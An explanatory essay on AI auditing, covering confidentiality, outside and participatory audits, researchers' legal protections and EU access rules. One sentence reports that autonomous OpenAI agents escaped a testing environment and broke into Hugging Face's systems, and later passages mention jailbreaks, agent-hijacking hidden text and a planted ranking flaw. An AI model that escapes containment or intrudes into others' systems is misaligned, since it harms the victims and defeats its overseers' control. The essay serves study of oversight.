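# Public and civil-society participation in AI audits, and the confidentiality of what auditors see

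## What an AI audit is and why auditors promise secrecy

In an AI audit, an auditor checks an AI system, or the company that builds it, against a claim, a standard or a concern, and reports the findings. The auditor might check whether a hiring tool scores men and women in the same way, or whether a developer applies the safeguards it advertises. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an unresolved dispute in which auditors want to see more of the models and companies resist, citing trade secrets and privacy. The dispute has become pressing because six AI companies have told the White House that they will each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

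Auditing is easy to confuse with related activities, such as a company testing its own model before release. Such testing produces useful evidence, but the people who collect it work for the firm that wants to sell the model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give an example from aviation. By the time of the 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people, the US regulator let Boeing certify 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who represented the regulator reported undue pressure from management.

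A model evaluation is narrower than an audit because it only measures some property of a model, such as how readily the model helps with a cyberattack. An auditor may run or repeat such tests, but also compares the results with what the company promised. The auditor may also read incident reports and meeting minutes or interview staff. Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a whole organisation by one component. Even if a model passes every test, the company may be using a different version internally without the safeguards.

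Government inspections differ from audits because the examiners are officials and the state can act on what they find. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) treat the two together in *Outsider Oversight* because public and private examiners look for much the same defects. Separating them is useful when discussing transparency, because what an official learns may never reach anyone outside government. In June 2026, a presidential order told a group led by the US National Security Agency to draw up a framework for early government access, which lets officials examine a developer's model for up to thirty days before its release. De Mooy (2026) calls that framework secretive in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*.

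### Who audits, and how much they see

Audits are usually classified by the auditor's relation to the company. In a first-party audit, the company examines its own product, as an in-house AI ethics team does. In a second-party audit, a customer examines the product or hires someone to do so. For example, a public agency might check facial recognition software for bias before buying it. A third-party auditor belongs to neither the developer nor its customers. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, acted as a third-party auditor when it reviewed the AI company Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

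People use these labels inconsistently. Some would call a consultant a third-party auditor even when the developer chooses, pays and briefs the consultant. Raji and colleagues think such an audit may differ from a first-party one only in name if its findings have little effect. People also don't usually call it an audit when journalists, academics or non-profits study a system uninvited, although these groups have found some of the most striking cases of algorithmic bias. There is no good reason to exclude their work here, since they check a system against a concern and report what they find.

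Auditors can have three levels of access to the model itself. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the model inputs and see its outputs. With grey-box access, the auditor also sees some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access includes everything, even the weights, which are the numerical parameters a model acquires in training. A thief who copied the weights could run the model. Deeper access lets auditors find more, but it also gives them more information that could leak. As of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only black-box access, according to Brundage and colleagues.

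### The argument for confidential audits

Why should an auditor promise to keep quiet about anything? The standard answer appears in a short passage by Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021), in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, a paper in the journal *Science* that condensed a report by 59 authors, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). With the implicit steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

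1. Outsiders cannot simply take a developer's word about its own systems, so someone must check the developer's claims against evidence.
2. Some of that evidence cannot be published, because it contains trade secrets or personal data, or because it would help an attacker.
3. An independent auditor can examine this evidence in confidence.
4. The auditor can then tell the public whether the claims are true without revealing the evidence.
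5. If the public has good reason to trust the auditor, it has good reason to rely on what the auditor reports.
6. Therefore the public can rely on well-audited claims even where it will never see the evidence.

Step 1 is the least controversial. Zornetta (2026), writing on European platform law, notes that critics have long seen online platforms' transparency reports as public relations, and holds that disclosure means little unless someone independent can verify it.

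Step 2 is surely true of some evidence, but how much depends on which of the three kinds of secret is involved. An auditor can often turn private conversations into statistics that expose nobody. A description of a flaw in a model's safeguards is dangerous mainly until the company fixes the flaw. A training method keeps its commercial value for as long as rivals lack it, and a summary detailed enough to be informative may give it away. Companies also have an interest in classing too much as secret. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* accepts that developers' worries about disclosure are justifiable, but says problems arise when those worries become a motive for evading scrutiny. Raji and colleagues found that every established audit system they surveyed gives auditors some access to confidential material, so they argue that the need to protect proprietary information is not a proper reason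 to shut auditors out. The argument for confidentiality therefore also counts against companies that might be expected to welcome it, because if confidentiality works, they can no longer use secrecy as an excuse for refusing access.

Step 4 supports keeping an auditor's evidence secret, but nothing in the argument supports keeping the finding secret too. Avin and colleagues say an auditor can give the public testimony that a claim is true, or the restricted information itself in anonymised or aggregated form. Both make the finding public while keeping the underlying evidence secret. The 2020 report said only that auditors' results "might be made publicly available". If they are not published, the conclusion in step 6 does not follow, though the audit may still do some good inside the company.

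That leaves step 5, on which the argument mostly depends. Avin and colleagues say it works only if people trust the auditors, a failed audit has real consequences, and auditors have strong incentives to report accurately and protection when they raise concerns. They suggest that reputation, together with backing from government and civil society, would help supply those incentives. The paper offers no evidence that these conditions already hold for AI auditors.

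### The comparison with financial auditing

The obvious precedent for an AI audit is the audit of company accounts. An auditor goes through a company's ledgers, which investors cannot do, and publishes an opinion on whether its financial statements are sound. Brundage and colleagues apply nearly the same scheme to AI. The system card, a developer's public description of a model's properties and risks, takes the place of the financial statement, and safety and security measures take the place of the internal controls that accountants examine. Financial audits show that outsiders can routinely review extremely sensitive records.

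It is weaker support for step 5. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for consulting to it. Enron overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. Investors could not tell whether Andersen's opinion was careful or compliant, because they could not see what Andersen saw. The United States responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which set up a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. Public trust in financial audits therefore rests partly on a body that checks the auditors' work. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still recommending that policymakers create one for AI. Even with such a board, many people believe that a clean audit rules out fraud, but auditors promise only "reasonable assurance" and have a weak record of catching deliberate deception.

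Secrecy can also hide bad auditing. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of monitoring by the accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, whose audits missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews in advance. Since the audits were confidential, other researchers and non-profits could not check them.

Accountants also work to settled standards, whereas Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit. A developer can alter a model within days of the auditor leaving, but last year's accounts stay the same. A lapse in security also carries a different kind of risk, because someone who steals a model's weights has the product itself, while someone who steals a ledger only learns about the business.

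### Transparent to whom

Whether audits make AI "more transparent" depends on who is supposed to learn more, because the auditor, a regulator and the public can each learn more without the others doing so. Brundage and colleagues reserve "transparency" for full public disclosure, and note that other people also use it for what companies tell regulators in private. Their definition is simple, but an assessment of transparency should measure the differences between what the three groups learn.

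Under European law, regulators can see more of an audit report than the public can. The Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to undergo independent audits, and under the EU's detailed audit rules, published on EUR-Lex, these should take place at least once a year. Article 42 of the Act allows a platform to cut material from the public version of the report if publishing it might reveal confidential information, create significant security weaknesses, undermine public security or harm users. The platform must then send the complete report and its reasons for the cuts to the European Commission and the national regulator, so they can judge whether the cuts were honest.

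An audit can also inform hardly anyone but the auditor. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit from a consultancy called ORCAA. According to Raji and colleagues, the consultants reviewed the documentation of just one of the company's assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. HireVue handled the public communication of the results itself, and anyone who wanted to read them, including a rejected applicant, had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The public therefore learned only what HireVue chose to announce.

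Publishing a report does not always close this gap. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had seven questions, agreed in advance, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Under such a rule, readers may learn the investigators' judgement but see very little of the evidence for it.

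### The two claims at issue

The first claim is that AI becomes more transparent when more kinds of people take part in audits, including the people AI systems make decisions about and civil society (non-profits, academics, journalists and community organisations that act independently of companies and governments). *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes a growing literature holding that evidence about AI is credible only if outsiders can scrutinise models independently, while developers decide which outsiders get access and on what terms. Different people also ask different questions. Raji and colleagues give the example of companies that make policing software, which naturally attend to the police who buy it, while the residents whose safety depends on it may want something else. But more auditors asking more questions would add little to public knowledge if every audit were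 done on HireVue's terms.

The second claim is that a promise of confidentiality keeps the added risk of leaks and security breaches acceptable. Employees already know the secrets, so some risk exists without auditors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 employees can see a document and the company gives ten auditors access. If the auditors are as careful as the staff, the expected number of leaks rises by 1%; if each auditor is ten times as likely to leak, it rises by 10%. But if only 20 employees could already see the document, ten equally careful auditors raise the expected number by 50%. The added risk therefore depends as much on which secret is involved as on who the auditors are. An auditor who works for several rival developers may also carry knowledge from one client to the next.

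A leak happens when someone who was allowed to have information discloses it, deliberately or by accident, as when an auditor emails a draft report to the wrong address. In a security breach, someone gets access to information they were not allowed to have, as when a thief copies the draft from the auditor's laptop. A non-disclosure agreement gives the auditor a reason not to disclose information, but it doesn't stop a thief. Even an auditor who is allowed to query a model can commit a breach. Goyal and colleagues note that people can extract a model's training data just by querying it, and an auditor who did so would exceed their permission, which covered the model's answers and not the data behind them.

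## Audits made from outside the company

Many auditors never sign a non-disclosure agreement because they ask the company for nothing. Journalists, academics and civil-society groups can study an AI system from what anyone can see, buy or collect in public, and they decide for themselves what to publish. The method behind these outside audits is older than AI. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, trace it to US government economists who wanted to detect racial discrimination in housing. In the classic version, two people of different races ask about the same flat. They match in income and everything else that ought to matter, so if the landlord treats them differently, race is the likely reason.

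### How outsiders collect evidence

The paired query is the closest descendant of the housing test. An auditor sends a system two inputs that differ in one respect, such as the name on a CV, and repeats this until any difference in the outputs is unlikely to be due to chance. Bloomberg reporters used a similar method on the image generator Stable Diffusion. They changed the category of person in one simple prompt and examined 5,100 of the resulting images for bias.

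Some systems respond to a user's history as well as the latest input. To study them, auditors open test accounts, known as sock puppets, give each a different profile and record what the system shows it. Because auditors control the whole profile, they can fairly easily work out why two accounts saw different things. Real people don't behave like scripted accounts, though, so it is harder to know whether they would see the same things.

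Outside auditors can use data donated by a platform's users, who install software that sends the auditor a copy of what the platform shows them. The Markup, an American news organisation, used donations from its Citizen Browser project to investigate discriminatory advertising on Facebook. But volunteers differ from one another in many ways at once, so the auditor can only guess why the platform showed them different things.

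Public records requests help outside auditors study systems that governments use, but private companies rarely have to answer them. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county and checked which of them faced new charges. Public bodies sometimes release more than scores. Journalists who studied Rotterdam's system for detecting welfare fraud could control the model's parameters, a level of access that Hartmann and colleagues place between grey-box and white-box.

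### One audit from question to consequence

*Gender Shades* (2018), by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested whether commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph works equally well for everyone. The two had no more access to the software than a paying customer. The usual collections of test photographs were unsuitable because around 80% or more of the faces in them were lighter-skinned, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own from pictures of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They labelled each face by gender and skin type, and about 270 were darker-skinned women. They then ran all the photographs through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

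A customer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed how much the error rates differed between groups. IBM's product classified about 88% of the faces correctly, but it was wrong about 34.7% of the darker-skinned women and only 0.3% of the lighter-skinned men. Face++ misclassified 34.5% of the darker-skinned women and Microsoft 20.8%, while neither exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

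Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test later in 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions, and the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 17.0% at IBM, 4.1% at Face++ and 1.5% at Microsoft. Two companies that the first audit had left out, Amazon and Kairos, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. This suggests that the first three improved because the first audit had named them publicly. But the comparison is small, and because both audits used the same photographs, the companies may have improved more on these faces than on faces in general.

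The audit also exposed a gap in official testing. According to Raji and colleagues, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had tested facial recognition for years before the audit without measuring demographic differences. When NIST measured them in 2019, it found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. In June 2020, IBM left the general facial recognition business, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to American police, at least for a time. Those decisions came during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, so the audit's influence on them is hard to judge.

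### Arguments over the right measure

An outside auditor who wants a striking result could try several measures and publish the worst result. Hartmann and colleagues accept this but reply that other researchers can quickly check the result, and that civil-society groups have no interest in ruining their own reputations. The argument over COMPAS supports the point about quick checks, but also shows that checking doesn't settle everything.

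ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated about 45% of the black defendants as higher risk but only about 23% of the white ones. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both can be true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 people in each of two groups, and that 50 people in group A and 20 in group B will reoffend. The software catches 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend:

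| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders the software flags | 30 | 12 |
| Everyone the software flags | 50 | 20 |
| People flagged wrongly | 20 | 8 |
| People who will not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| Share of these flagged wrongly | 40% | 10% |

The software is equally reliable for both groups by Northpointe's kind of measure, yet someone in group A who does not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged. When the groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally cannot equalise both measures. Academics could work this out because ProPublica had published its data and method. Which measure a court should care about is a moral and legal question that more data will not answer.

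### Why only some audits lead to change

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) compares 341 academic papers published between 2018 and 2022 with work by journalists, civil society, government bodies, law firms, and consultants and companies. It defines an auditor as internal if it has a contract with the organisation it audits and external if it does not. By that definition, the firms that platforms hire for their yearly audits under the Digital Services Act are internal, although many people would call them third parties.

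They sorted the papers by subject. Most examined a product, model or algorithm. Others examined a dataset or an "ecosystem", meaning the communities and institutions around a system, and some were commentary on auditing itself. Some form of the word "bias" appeared in 32.5% of the abstracts about products, but "accountability" appeared in only 14%. Among abstracts about ecosystems, "accountability" appeared in 33.3%, but that is five of only 15. Counting words is a crude test, since an audit can change a product even if its abstract doesn't contain the word "accountability".

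In the cases reviewed, academics often stopped once they had measured a problem and published a paper. The audits with visible results tended to name a particular company or system, ask for a particular change, and reach people who could press for it. In Idaho, for example, the American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against cuts to support for people with developmental disabilities, after an algorithm had set the amounts. HireVue, whose commissioned audit had told the public little, did not say it would stop using facial analysis until the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had filed a complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission.

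Birhane and colleagues judge that journalists' audits had the greatest effect of any group's, but their comparison doesn't show that a typical journalist's audit does more than a typical academic's. They compared two of the most prominent outlets, ProPublica and The Markup, with hundreds of ordinary conference papers. They also counted media coverage, which journalists get almost automatically, as a form of impact. They conclude that the type of auditor matters less than the audit's goal, target, design and communication. Outside auditors can publish their findings but are easy to ignore. Auditors inside a company can see more, though they may still fail to persuade its managers.

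*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes audits of an algorithm used by DUO, the Dutch student-finance agency. Concerns about fairness prompted outside auditors to examine it, and DUO gave them data and documents. Their finding of discrimination led to recourse for the people affected. *Data Patching* (2026) points out that a good audit can lose its value when the system changes. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) discusses audits of software that interprets mixed DNA samples for criminal cases. These audits can meet the written standard without achieving what its writers intended, so a loose standard may lend credibility to a weak audit.

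### Legal threats

An outside auditor doesn't need the company's permission, but the company can still make the work difficult. Researchers at New York University asked Facebook users to donate copies of the advertisements they saw. Facebook sent the researchers a cease-and-desist letter, and in August 2021 it disabled their accounts. The German non-profit AlgorithmWatch used donated data to study Instagram, which Facebook owns, and dropped the project after Facebook threatened it. Hartmann and colleagues write that Facebook sued AlgorithmWatch, but Raji and colleagues describe only a legal threat. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, subpoenaed civil-society watchdogs, legally demanding documents or testimony. Answering a subpoena can be expensive for a small organisation, even one that isn't accused of wrongdoing.

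Companies often cite privacy in these disputes, and the concern can be genuine. Someone who donates a copy of their whole feed also shares posts by friends who never agreed to take part. The concern is weaker when the software collects only advertisements, as the New York University tool was designed to do.

In the United States, much of the legal risk comes from two statutes. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who get around technical protections on copyrighted work. In 2022, the Department of Justice said that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. An executive of HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting software flaws, said in CyberScoop's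 *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy may not cover much AI research. Testing a chatbot for racial bias, for instance, may not count as security research.

A company can end outside research on its chatbot or image generator by closing the researcher's account. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, note that researchers usually need an account to use these systems and that the outputs, unlike many social media posts, are not public. They know of account suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended, without warning or explanation, an artist who had found what he called a "visual plagiarism problem" in its image generator.

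This evidence comes from the researchers' own experience and informal conversations with colleagues, so it cannot show how common suspensions are. It also leaves out anyone who was too worried to start an audit. Some who went ahead chose safer topics, or worked on models such as Meta's Llama 2, which they could download and run on their own machines. Researchers may therefore have scrutinised some models more than others for reasons that have little to do with risk.

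### Safe harbours and flaw reports

Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue people for good-faith research that follows its published rules. Researchers would have to protect users' privacy, avoid damage, report flaws promptly and keep the details of a dangerous flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would try not to suspend researchers' accounts, and would restore any suspended by mistake.

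Protection from lawsuits depends on what people did, which a court can examine afterwards, so it guards reasonably well against criminals who claim to be researchers. Someone who stole data or sold an exploit would have no protection.

Protecting researchers' accounts from suspension is harder. A company that sees a user asking for bomb-making instructions has to decide at once whether to block them, and a researcher's questions may look identical to an attacker's. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits could vet researchers in advance, give them access, and take responsibility for any misuse of it. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's data. Under this arrangement the company would no longer choose the researchers, but independent researchers without the right connections might still struggle to get access. As an alternative,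 Longpre and colleagues suggest an open appeals process for suspended accounts.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for flaw reports, company reporting programmes with a broad scope and legal safe harbours, and shared infrastructure to pass each report to everyone the flaw affects. A prompt that defeats one company's safeguards may also work on its rivals' models, so telling only that company can leave the others exposed.

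Companies have adopted parts of the 2024 proposal. After seeing a draft, OpenAI extended its legal safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". But a February 2025 policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reported that none of the seven developers in the 2024 study comprehensively protected outside research. HackerOne (2026) launched a safe harbour for AI research that any of its customers can adopt, but named no company that had done so.

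HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* would settle much of the legal problem. A company that adopts it promises not to sue over good-faith research, waives terms of service that would forbid the work, and agrees to speak up for the researcher if someone else sues. The company does not expressly promise to keep the researcher's account open.

In its bug bounty policy of May 2026, Anthropic also promises not to sue researchers, but only if they acted in good faith "in our sole determination". Longpre and colleagues had called this kind of wording the most important thing to change, because it lets a company embarrassed by a finding decide whether the researcher deserves protection. The policy covers flaws in Anthropic's infrastructure and code, but not harmful model outputs or jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards), which researchers can report by email. Anthropic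 has a separate *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* for universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request.

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) also began paying for reports of safety problems that are not ordinary security bugs. These include hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks are generally out of scope, although the company runs private campaigns on some. Researchers accepted into OpenAI's programme on biological risks must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's general policy likewise asks researchers to say nothing about a flaw until the company gives written permission. A short delay protects users while engineers fix the problem, but without a deadline, the researcher gives up much of the freedom that made an outside audit attractive.

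Disclose.io, which campaigns for the protection of security researchers, reviewed ten US state bills on frontier AI in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). None of the bills had a safe harbour for security research done with the help of AI.

### A legal right to data in Europe

A safe harbour protects only people who already have a way to study a system. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act obliges very large online platforms and search engines to give data to vetted researchers. As Hartmann and colleagues explain, these researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and show that they need the data to study systemic risks in the EU. They must also publish their results free of charge.

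A researcher applies to a national regulator, which vets the application and sends the request to the platform. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it does not have the data or because sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information, including trade secrets. If it asks for changes, it must suggest another way to meet the request. The regulator decides, so the platform cannot refuse simply by calling the data secret.

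Most newspapers and many campaign groups don't qualify as research organisations. Hartmann and colleagues object to this because journalists carried out many of the best-known audits and non-profits often supplied expertise about the people affected. But a separate part of Article 40 lets researchers from non-profits use data that is already public on a platform, if they meet conditions on independence and data security.

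The detailed rules for non-public data took effect on 29 October 2025. The first enforcement cases concerned public data. That October, the European Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to obtain such data. In December 2025, two years after opening its case against X, the Commission fined the company €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access. Enforcement this slow is of little use to someone studying an election next month, but the fine gives other platforms a reason to cooperate sooner.

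### The gap in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has no equivalent of Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, and it gives researchers, journalists and campaigners no right to obtain training data or models. For most of the uses it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, the provider checks its own compliance. In some cases an outside organisation called a notified body does so. It can obtain training data and even the trained model, but must keep what it learns confidential. A voluntary Code of Practice calls for developers of the most powerful models to bring in outside evaluators, but it does not let outsiders demand access.

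Hartmann and colleagues argue that this leaves Europe with checks on compliance but too little independent oversight. They cite Wirecard, the German payments company whose auditors repeatedly missed a huge fraud that journalists eventually exposed. Because a company can learn to satisfy a fixed standard, it helps to have outsiders who can ask questions the standard omits. Hartmann and colleagues want even unvetted researchers to have black-box access and a legal right to scrape data, and vetted researchers to have more access.

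The case for some access is strong, but copying Article 40 would be awkward because that article covers a limited number of very large companies, while the AI Act also covers small firms and public agencies. A right to query a hiring tool is fairly simple to design, but a right to query a system that police use in investigations would need much tighter limits.

To protect company secrets, Hartmann and colleagues suggest non-disclosure clauses, anonymised data and vetting, together with safe harbours for auditors who reveal something by accident. These measures are sensible for auditors who see internal material but unnecessary for those who only use the public product. Hartmann and colleagues also say auditors should publish their results unless the results undeniably contain sensitive information or trade secrets. Without that rule, the non-disclosure clauses could silence the auditors whose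 independence Hartmann and colleagues want to protect.

Hartmann and colleagues are less convincing about money. The AI Now Institute, a research group, has warned that relying on outside audits shifts the burden onto researchers and affected communities who may lack the resources. Hartmann and colleagues reply that such audits should work alongside regulators and internal checks, and call for adequate funding. They suggest tax benefits, or a government-managed fund that companies pay into, but do not estimate the cost. Some evidence supports the fund. In a two-year randomised trial that Raji and colleagues cite, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a central pool paid them than when the audited firm did.

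### What outsiders can publish and what they cannot see

Outside auditors usually owe the company no secrecy, so they can publish their evidence along with their conclusion, and readers can repeat the test. The public therefore learns more from a modest test published this way than from a thorough one kept confidential. Anyone could repeat the test in *Gender Shades*, whereas outsiders could not repeat the audit that HireVue commissioned.

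Buolamwini and Gebru could not inspect the companies' training data, so they could show that the products worked poorly for darker-skinned women but not why. Similarly, Longpre and colleagues point out that when a chatbot doesn't answer, a tester may be unable to tell whether the model refused, a separate filter blocked the question, or the user interface cut off the reply. Outsiders also cannot test a model that the company uses only internally, or find out whether its managers already knew about a flaw.

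## Bringing affected people into an audit

In a participatory audit, people affected by a system help choose the questions, run the tests or judge the results, whether or not they have technical training. Researchers and reporters who audit a system from outside usually choose the questions themselves. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) defines participatory auditing as evaluating a system against the standards of the people who experience its effects, instead of standards that experts set.

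The people affected by an AI system are often not its users. *Community-led AI Audits*, by Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, gives the example of software that screens CVs. A human resources officer uses the software, but the outcome affects the applicants, so a company that consults only the software's users will never hear from them.

### Choosing the questions

Whoever sets the scope of an audit can decide much of its result. *Making Algorithms Public* (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice of scope as political. Auditors of HireVue's software for screening job applicants found no bias, but the company had not let them examine its most controversial features, including facial analysis. Another audit checked pymetrics' screening software against the "four-fifths rule", a US guideline that compares how often employers select people from different groups. The software passed,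 but the auditors had not tested combinations of characteristics, such as race and gender together.

Even an independent auditor can ask a narrower question than affected people would. *Gender Shades* tested whether facial analysis software was equally accurate for everyone. Some critics of police surveillance replied that better accuracy was the wrong goal, because police use such systems disproportionately in minority neighbourhoods. They wanted to ask whether police should have the technology at all.

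The Eticas Foundation, a non-profit that audits algorithms together with civil-society groups, has a nine-step method for involving communities. In the first six steps, before anyone collects data, the auditor and the community choose a system, study its context, map the people it affects, check what information they can lawfully obtain, build alliances and design the method. Community members know the system's quirks and how people really use it. They can also introduce the auditor to people who wouldn't talk to a stranger.

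Affected people need someone to explain how the system works and which questions the available data could answer. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues found that even experienced civil-rights organisers often know too little about AI to describe its effects or challenge them.

### Deciding what counts as harm

*Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI* (Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops in which 17 people without AI expertise, including patient representatives, teachers and parents, audited two tools. NHS Scotland uses the first, SPARRA, to predict which patients are likely to need hospital treatment in the next year. The second, the School Attachment Monitor, is a University of Glasgow prototype that analyses the speech of children aged five to nine to help psychologists and psychiatrists understand the children's bonds with their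 caregivers. The participants had to identify each tool's possible effects, work out how to measure them, and suggest how software could support an audit.

The participants easily identified effects, including some that existing lists of AI harms leave out. According to the University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026), the developers seemed not to have considered some of these effects. The researchers had set out to look for risks and harms, but the participants changed the exercise by asking to record benefits as well. This was a sensible correction, since an audit that counts only harms will make a tool that does a lot of good and a little damage look bad.

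Deciding how to measure the effects was much harder. The participants found it daunting, and did better with step-by-step prompts and examples of measures from earlier work. For instance, a parent might realise that the speech tool could misjudge a child with a stammer, but would probably need a statistician to work out how many recordings to test.

The group was small, and one of the tools came from the university that led the research. All the participants felt strongly that affected people should help develop AI, but people who volunteer for a workshop on the subject are likely to think so.

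In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) gave a simpler task to more people. Their 110 participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants first watched a short video on AI bias, answered two questions about it, and followed a worked example by a fictional social worker. Each then read up to three of 13 descriptions of government AI systems, such as one that ranks applicants for public housing. They rated how risky a mistake would be and picked out the groups it might harm.

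Of these participants, 81.5% named at least one group that the researchers considered at risk, but on average they named only about 52% of the groups on the researchers' list. They usually spotted risks connected with race and national origin, but missed age more than half the time and spotted parental status only 29% of the time. The list reflected the researchers' own judgement, so the 52% measures agreement with them as well as skill. The researchers counted any group not on the list, such as veterans, as a false positive, although some participants may have seen a risk that the researchers had missed.

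Jackson and colleagues argue that a good auditor also weighs competing values, which they call normative reasoning. The participants adapted their judgements to the case. On a five-point scale, they gave an average risk of 4.33 to a system for detecting immigration fraud and 3.20 to one for optimising renewable energy. Their ratings also rose with severity as rated by the researchers, but only by 0.14 points for each step on the five-point severity scale. At that rate, moving from the mildest case to the most severe would add little more than half a point.

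Eric's example may have steered participants towards concerns about social equity, and many of them probably had no personal stake in the systems. The study is good evidence that ordinary people can reason sensibly about public-sector AI after a short introduction, but weaker evidence about what affected people would add.

### Running tests

Eticas ranks audit methods by how directly a community can take part. Community members can use a system under conditions they helped design, donate records of their normal use, or tell an interviewer how the system affects them. When an auditor writes a program to query a platform, or reads source code, members mostly advise and observe, though they can help design test accounts based on people like them.

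Software can make testing easier. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes IndieLabel, in which a user labels a small sample of a model's outputs and the software estimates how that person would label the rest. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built WeAudit, which lets users compare AI-generated outputs, discuss what they notice and write structured reports for developers. But *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study with educators in Hawai‘i, notes that designers have paid less attention to the needs of specific communities. Companies often recruit testers from crowdworking sites instead, which may not produce the most useful results.

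*Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) points out that existing methods rely on people reporting bad experiences, so they can miss harms that develop from how someone uses a personalised system. For example, a person might enjoy talking to a chatbot that agrees with them more each week and never think of complaining.

People can also miss a flaw because the system has impressed them. In late 2025, Rezk and colleagues ran three workshops in which 21 people, many of them students, tried two ways of searching Wikipedia. One matched keywords, and the other used a neural network to rank articles by meaning. For the search "famous doctor", the neural system scored a perfect 1 and the keyword system 0.09 on a standard measure of how well a system places relevant results near the top. Participants still noticed that the neural system's results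 were mostly European men, which a relevance score does not measure. But they may have known what to look for, because the facilitators had already shown them a search for "chemist" whose results lacked diversity.

The researchers then planted a flaw by adding the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to the title and summary of one person's biography. This moved the biography from 17th place into the top five for a search on Tylenol, an American painkiller brand. Although the participants saw only those five results, in all three workshops they accepted the ranking until the facilitators had prompted them several times to look more closely. They had just watched the neural system do well and had come to trust it.

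### Why variety matters more than numbers

To see how much such shared blind spots matter, suppose each auditor has a 30% chance of noticing a particular flaw. If five auditors work independently, the chance that they all miss it is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so at least one of them finds it 83% of the time. But if all five notice the same things, the chance of finding it stays at 30%. Two independent auditors, with a 51% chance of finding the flaw, would do better than any number of auditors who all notice the same things.

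Real groups fall between these extremes. If each of the 21 people in the search workshops had had an independent 30% chance of spotting the planted flaw, all of them would have missed it only about once in 1,800 attempts. Each person's chance may have been much lower than 30%, but their chances were also probably not independent, because they had seen the same system succeed at the same task.

Twitter's image-cropping tool shows the value of having varied testers. A viral tweet revealed that the tool disproportionately cropped out Black faces. Other people then tested it, as Geiger and colleagues recount, and found similar biases against people who were elderly, disabled or heavy, and against images that included Arabic script. More people testing only for race would probably have missed the problem with Arabic.

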